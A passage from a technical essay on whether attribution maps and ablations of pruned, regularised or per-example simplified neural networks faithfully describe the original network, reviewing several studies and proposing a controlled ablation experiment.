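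One response is to report an input's importance for every good model instead of for one. Ewald and colleagues describe several methods of this kind. The first, by Fisher and colleagues, calculates the range of an input's importance across the Rashomon set. In the four-input example with exact copies, ablating x1 raises the error by anything from 0 to 2 across the linear networks that have zero error and no negative weights. The same is true of x3. Ablating x2 raises the error by 0.5 in all of these networks, and ablating x4 never raises it.

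These ranges show that every accurate network of this type needs x2 and that x1 and x3 can replace each other. They cannot show which of the two a particular network uses. The ranges may also change with the data, so *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) recalculates importance on many resampled versions of the dataset.

### Regularisation changes which inputs a network relies on

Penalties can also change reliance in a more useful way, by discouraging a network from using a misleading input. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, studied this with DecoyMNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner of each image. The shade of the patch matches the digit exactly in the training images but is unrelated to it in the test images, so a network that relies on the patch does badly on the test.

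Networks trained without any regularisation got only 22% right in the worst-scoring group of test images. Ghitu and colleagues compared these networks with ones trained using masks that mark the patch in the training images. One such method, "right for the right reasons", penalises the gradient of the output with respect to the masked pixels and also uses weight decay. It raised accuracy in the worst group to 85%.

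When Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of training images that had masks, accuracy hardly changed for this method and three others. It fell quickly when they moved the strength of weight decay away from its tuned value. These results cast doubt on the natural explanation that the masks taught the network to ignore the patch. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that in many earlier studies weight decay may have mainly controlled reliance on misleading inputs, or at least been an indispensable part of the method.

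A gradient penalty acts only at the training images, so the network can still respond strongly to other shades of the patch. Weight decay makes the gradient change more slowly as the patch changes, which helps a small gradient stay small. But it does not distinguish misleading pixels from useful ones, and strong weight decay also hampers learning from the digit. The best of the new methods, which limits how much the gradient can change anywhere within a range of patch values, reached 95% in the worst group without weight decay and failed only when there were no masks.

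On a harder task with coloured patches on skin images, the masks mattered somewhat more, but weight decay was still one of the most important settings. The evidence is indirect because accuracy can also fall when too much weight decay prevents a network from learning the task. Ablating the patch at each weight decay strength would separate the two causes. Even so, it seems clear that weight decay strength can affect how much a network relies on an input.

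A network trained with a penalty therefore doesn't reliably show which inputs a network trained without one uses. It may omit some of them or add others. In the linear example with exact copies, training without a penalty can produce a network that ignores x3, whereas weight decay eventually gives both copies equal weight. The simplified network then depends on an input that the original does not use, which is the opposite of what happened with pruning.

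### Steadier attributions and truer ones

Before 2025, most research on weight decay and attribution maps was about a different question, whether weight decay makes the maps steadier. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) added noise to small photographs, keeping it too faint to change the network's output much, and compared the maps before and after. With more weight decay, the two maps were more alike. Accuracy stayed good for decay strengths from 0.00005 to 0.005 but dropped sharply above 0.01.

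To explain why this should happen, they also proved that the sizes of the weights put an upper limit on the curvature of the network's output, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input changes. Their strongest combination used weight decay, a smoother activation function and a direct penalty on curvature. It raised the average correlation between the gradient maps of an image and its noisy version from 0.32 to 0.73.

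*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) found the same effect for methods that remove inputs instead of calculating gradients, including Shapley values. Smaller weights limit how quickly the output itself can change, which limits how quickly these scores can change.

But a steady map can be wrong. A map that gave every pixel the same score would never change, and it would contain no information about the network. Weight decay also changes the network, so a steadier map may accurately describe a smoother function but be no better at describing the network trained without weight decay.

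In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing whether the maps are true. They trained networks to classify time series with different amounts of dropout, L1 penalty and L2 penalty. They then took the parts of each series that a map ranked highest, replaced them with average values, and measured the effect on the prediction.

When Löffler and colleagues replaced the values at single time points, light dropout gave better maps than either penalty on all three datasets. The L1 penalty helped on all three when they replaced a continuous stretch instead, and the L2 penalty helped on two. Some networks had accuracies within 1% of each other but clearly different scores. They conclude that regularisation has a large but inconsistent effect on how faithful the maps are.

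The study's results are averages over only two random seeds, and in one comparison a random map scored fairly well, so small differences mean little. Still, the study gives no reason to expect regularisation to generally make attributions more accurate.

### When the simplified network is the one that matters

The best reply to the objection is that people often are not interested in the original network. If a hospital prunes a network, deploys the pruned version and deletes the original, the inputs of the pruned version are the right ones to report. Any other inputs the original used are as irrelevant as those the network used halfway through training.

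This reply fails when the original network has already made decisions. Suppose a bank used a network for two years and then pruned it, and the pruned version no longer takes the applicant's postcode. The earlier refusals may still have depended on postcode, because pruning may have transferred its role to an input that carries nearly the same information, such as the distance to the nearest branch. The bank would have to test the original network to find out whether postcode affected those refusals.

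Another reply is that a simplified network can stand in for the original if their outputs are close enough. Lin and colleagues prove that if two networks' outputs differ by at most ε for every possible input, each interventional Shapley value differs by at most 2ε. The bound is 2ε because a Shapley value averages differences between two predictions, each of which can shift by at most ε.

Two networks can agree closely on realistic data without agreeing "for every possible input". In the four-input example, the original network computes x1 + x2 + x3 and the pruned network computes 1.99x1 + x2, so their outputs differ by x3 − 0.99x1. This difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14 on realistic data, but its size is 1.99 at x1 = 1 and x3 = −1. Close agreement on test data therefore does not ensure that x3 has the same score in both networks.

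Under the observational rule, which fills in missing inputs with values that tend to accompany the others, the networks need to agree only on realistic data for the guarantee to hold. The scores therefore cannot distinguish networks that agree on such data but depend on different inputs. For example, if x3 is an exact copy of x1, the networks with weights (1, 1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 0) get identical observational scores, although only the first depends on x3.

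### Pruning for one example at a time

Some researchers avoid replacing the original by pruning a temporary copy to explain a single prediction. Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, make many slightly altered versions of one image by masking, recolouring and cropping it. They run these through the network and record the signals that enter and leave each layer. For each layer they then look for a sparse weight matrix W that minimises

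‖WX − Y‖²,

where X contains the signals entering the layer and Y the signals leaving it in the original network. Finally, they compute an attribution map from the sparse copy and use it to explain the original, which they leave unchanged.

The maps were tested on a ResNet-50 image classifier trained to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contained a particular emoji. The emoji's pixels should therefore be responsible for almost all of that answer. The score is 50 at chance and 100 when every emoji pixel ranks above every other pixel. All ten attribution methods scored higher on the sparse copies than on the original network, and their average rose from 91.0 to 96.6.

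Nobody knows the correct map for ordinary photographs, so the researchers added pixels to a blank image, highest-ranked first, and recorded how quickly the original network's confidence in its answer rose. A faster version of SPADE raised the average score from 44.2 to 47.2, but it lowered the score of LIME, the best of the ten methods on this test, from 73.2 to 65.4.

They also showed 24 volunteers a computer-generated picture of what a particular output of the network responds to, and asked which of two regions in a photograph activated that output. The volunteers chose the expected region 69.8% of the time when the picture came from a sparse copy of the network and 56.7% when it came from the original. The expected answers came from another attribution method applied to the original network, so the experiment measures agreement with that method, which may be wrong.

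These are good results, and the emoji test is especially convincing because it has a known answer. But an emoji has no substitute elsewhere in the image, so the test does not cover redundant inputs. Since SPADE chooses new values for the surviving weights, it could in principle use x1 to compensate for removing x3, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also used images with planted emojis to choose how much to prune each layer, although they report that the same settings worked for other emojis and for ordinary photographs.

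In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues show how pruning for one example can go wrong. They looked for small groups of neurons that reproduce a network's output for one image, then checked whether those neurons had been active in the original network. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for an image contributes nothing to that output, so it should not be part of the explanation.

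Pruning can activate neurons that were inactive in the original network. Suppose a neuron computes [a − b]₊, with a = 1 and b = 2. Its output is zero, but if pruning removes the neuron that supplies b, its output becomes 1. The pruned network can then use this signal to reproduce the original network's answer through a computation that the original never used.

Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm to show how many inactive neurons pruning can keep. When it kept 10% of the neurons in an image classifier, about 69% of those had been inactive in the original network. A published method that learns a gate for each neuron did much better when all the gates started open, but even then about 8% of the neurons it kept had been inactive.

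They recommend choosing neurons by their contribution to the original output, estimated as a neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. An inactive neuron then scores zero and cannot be selected. Attribution maps built from these neurons did considerably better than maps from the same formulas applied directly to pixels. SPADE also has a partial safeguard, because it is designed to match the original signals at every layer, not only the final output.

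### A test that would settle a case

An experiment can determine whether the surviving inputs describe the original network for a given method and type of data. The data should contain inputs whose roles the experimenter knows, such as a relevant input with no substitute, a pair of near copies and some pure noise. The four-input example has all of these. With a real dataset, the experimenter could add a slightly noisy copy of an existing input and a shuffled column of numbers.

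The experimenter would train perhaps 20 networks from different random seeds and save them. In each network, they would ablate every input separately and every group of redundant inputs together, and record the changes in output and error. They would need both measures because ablating a noise input that the network has fitted may reduce the error, even though the network uses that input. They would also shuffle each input, first freely and then only among plausible values, to see whether its effect appears only on unrealistic data.

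Researchers would then make two copies of each network, prune and retrain one, and give the other the same further training without pruning. This control is needed because, in Zhang's vision-transformer study, further training alone often changed the results as much as pruning did. To test a penalty or early stopping, they would compare runs with the same starting weights and order of examples. The penalised and unpenalised networks should also train for the same length of time. For early stopping, the original is the same run continued to the end, so the extra training is the difference being studied.

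If Optimal Brain Surgeon removes x3 and x4 from the linear network with weights (1, 1, 1, 0), repeating the ablations on both copies would raise the error by the following amounts.

| Input ablated | Original | Control with further training | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (near copy of x3) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| x2 (no substitute) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x3 (near copy of x1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x4 (noise) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
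| x1 and x3 together | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.98 |

The control has not changed, so pruning caused the differences. Judging by the pruned network, we would be wrong about x3 and greatly overstate the original's reliance on x1. But we would be almost exactly right about x2, the noise and the pair as a whole. In this case, the surviving inputs show which groups of inputs the original used, but not how much it relied on each input within a redundant group.

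If the control also stopped using x3, further training would probably be why the pruned network stopped using it. If the original network had fitted the noise in x4 and the pruned network had dropped x4, the surviving inputs would be a better guide to the target than to the original network. A method that is good at selecting relevant inputs would be expected to drop x4 in this way, so its success at selection doesn't show that it describes the original network accurately.

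With several seeds, the experimenter can also check whether each pruned network's ablation results resemble those of its own original more than those of originals trained from other seeds. If they do, pruning has preserved something specific to that network. Otherwise, the surviving inputs reflect the data and the pruning method rather than the particular original.
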